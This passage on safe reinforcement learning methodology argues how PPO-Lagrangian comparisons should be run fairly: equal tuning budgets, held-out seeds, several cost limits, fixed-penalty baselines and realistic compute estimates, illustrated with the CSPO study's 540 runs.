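PPO-Lagrangian can also serve as a target for agents that must learn from human judgments which behavior is unsafe because nobody has specified a cost function. In a simulator with a true cost function, researchers can give that function to PPO-Lagrangian and hide it from the agent learning from human judgments. The gap between their results then estimates how much that agent loses by having to learn the cost function.

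A comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is fair only if both agents use the same base algorithm and settings. Even then, PPO-Lagrangian isn't an upper bound, because its multiplier can settle at a value that produces the wrong cost, and its policy can get stuck in cautious behavior. An agent trained on a slightly wrong cost could beat it by luck. A better reference would be a reward-cost frontier from agents trained on the true cost with different fixed multipliers, because it would show whether the agent had earned more reward at the same cost or had incurred a different cost.

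### What a fair comparison requires

Both algorithms should have the same tuning budget, as in the 2019 grid search by Chow and colleagues. For PPO-Lagrangian, the search should cover the multiplier's settings and ordinary PPO settings such as the clipping range and the number of passes, because the PPO settings mattered more in CRAX. It should also cover the cost limit used in training when the final test is stricter than a limit on average cost.

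The final results need seeds that were not used for tuning. If a researcher tries five equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average, by chance alone. If only the new algorithm is tuned this way, it gains this advantage over the baseline without being any better.

Evaluations should test each algorithm at two or more cost limits, chosen where the reward-cost frontier has different slopes. They should report the spread of costs between seeds, because average costs of 24.9 and 25.5 are often indistinguishable. They should also include a well-chosen fixed penalty as a baseline, to show whether learning the multiplier helped.

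This takes a lot of computation but is possible. A run in the multiplier study took about 23 processor-core hours. Trying five settings at two limits with five seeds each takes 50 runs, and running ten new seeds at each limit takes another 20. The total for one algorithm on one task is about 1,600 core-hours, or about four days on a 16-core machine.

The main CSPO comparison tested twelve algorithms on nine tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 540 runs. The same number of runs would have covered a fully tuned comparison of CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm it extends, on nearly four tasks. That would have tested fewer algorithms but given much better evidence on whether CSPO improves on PPO-Lagrangian.
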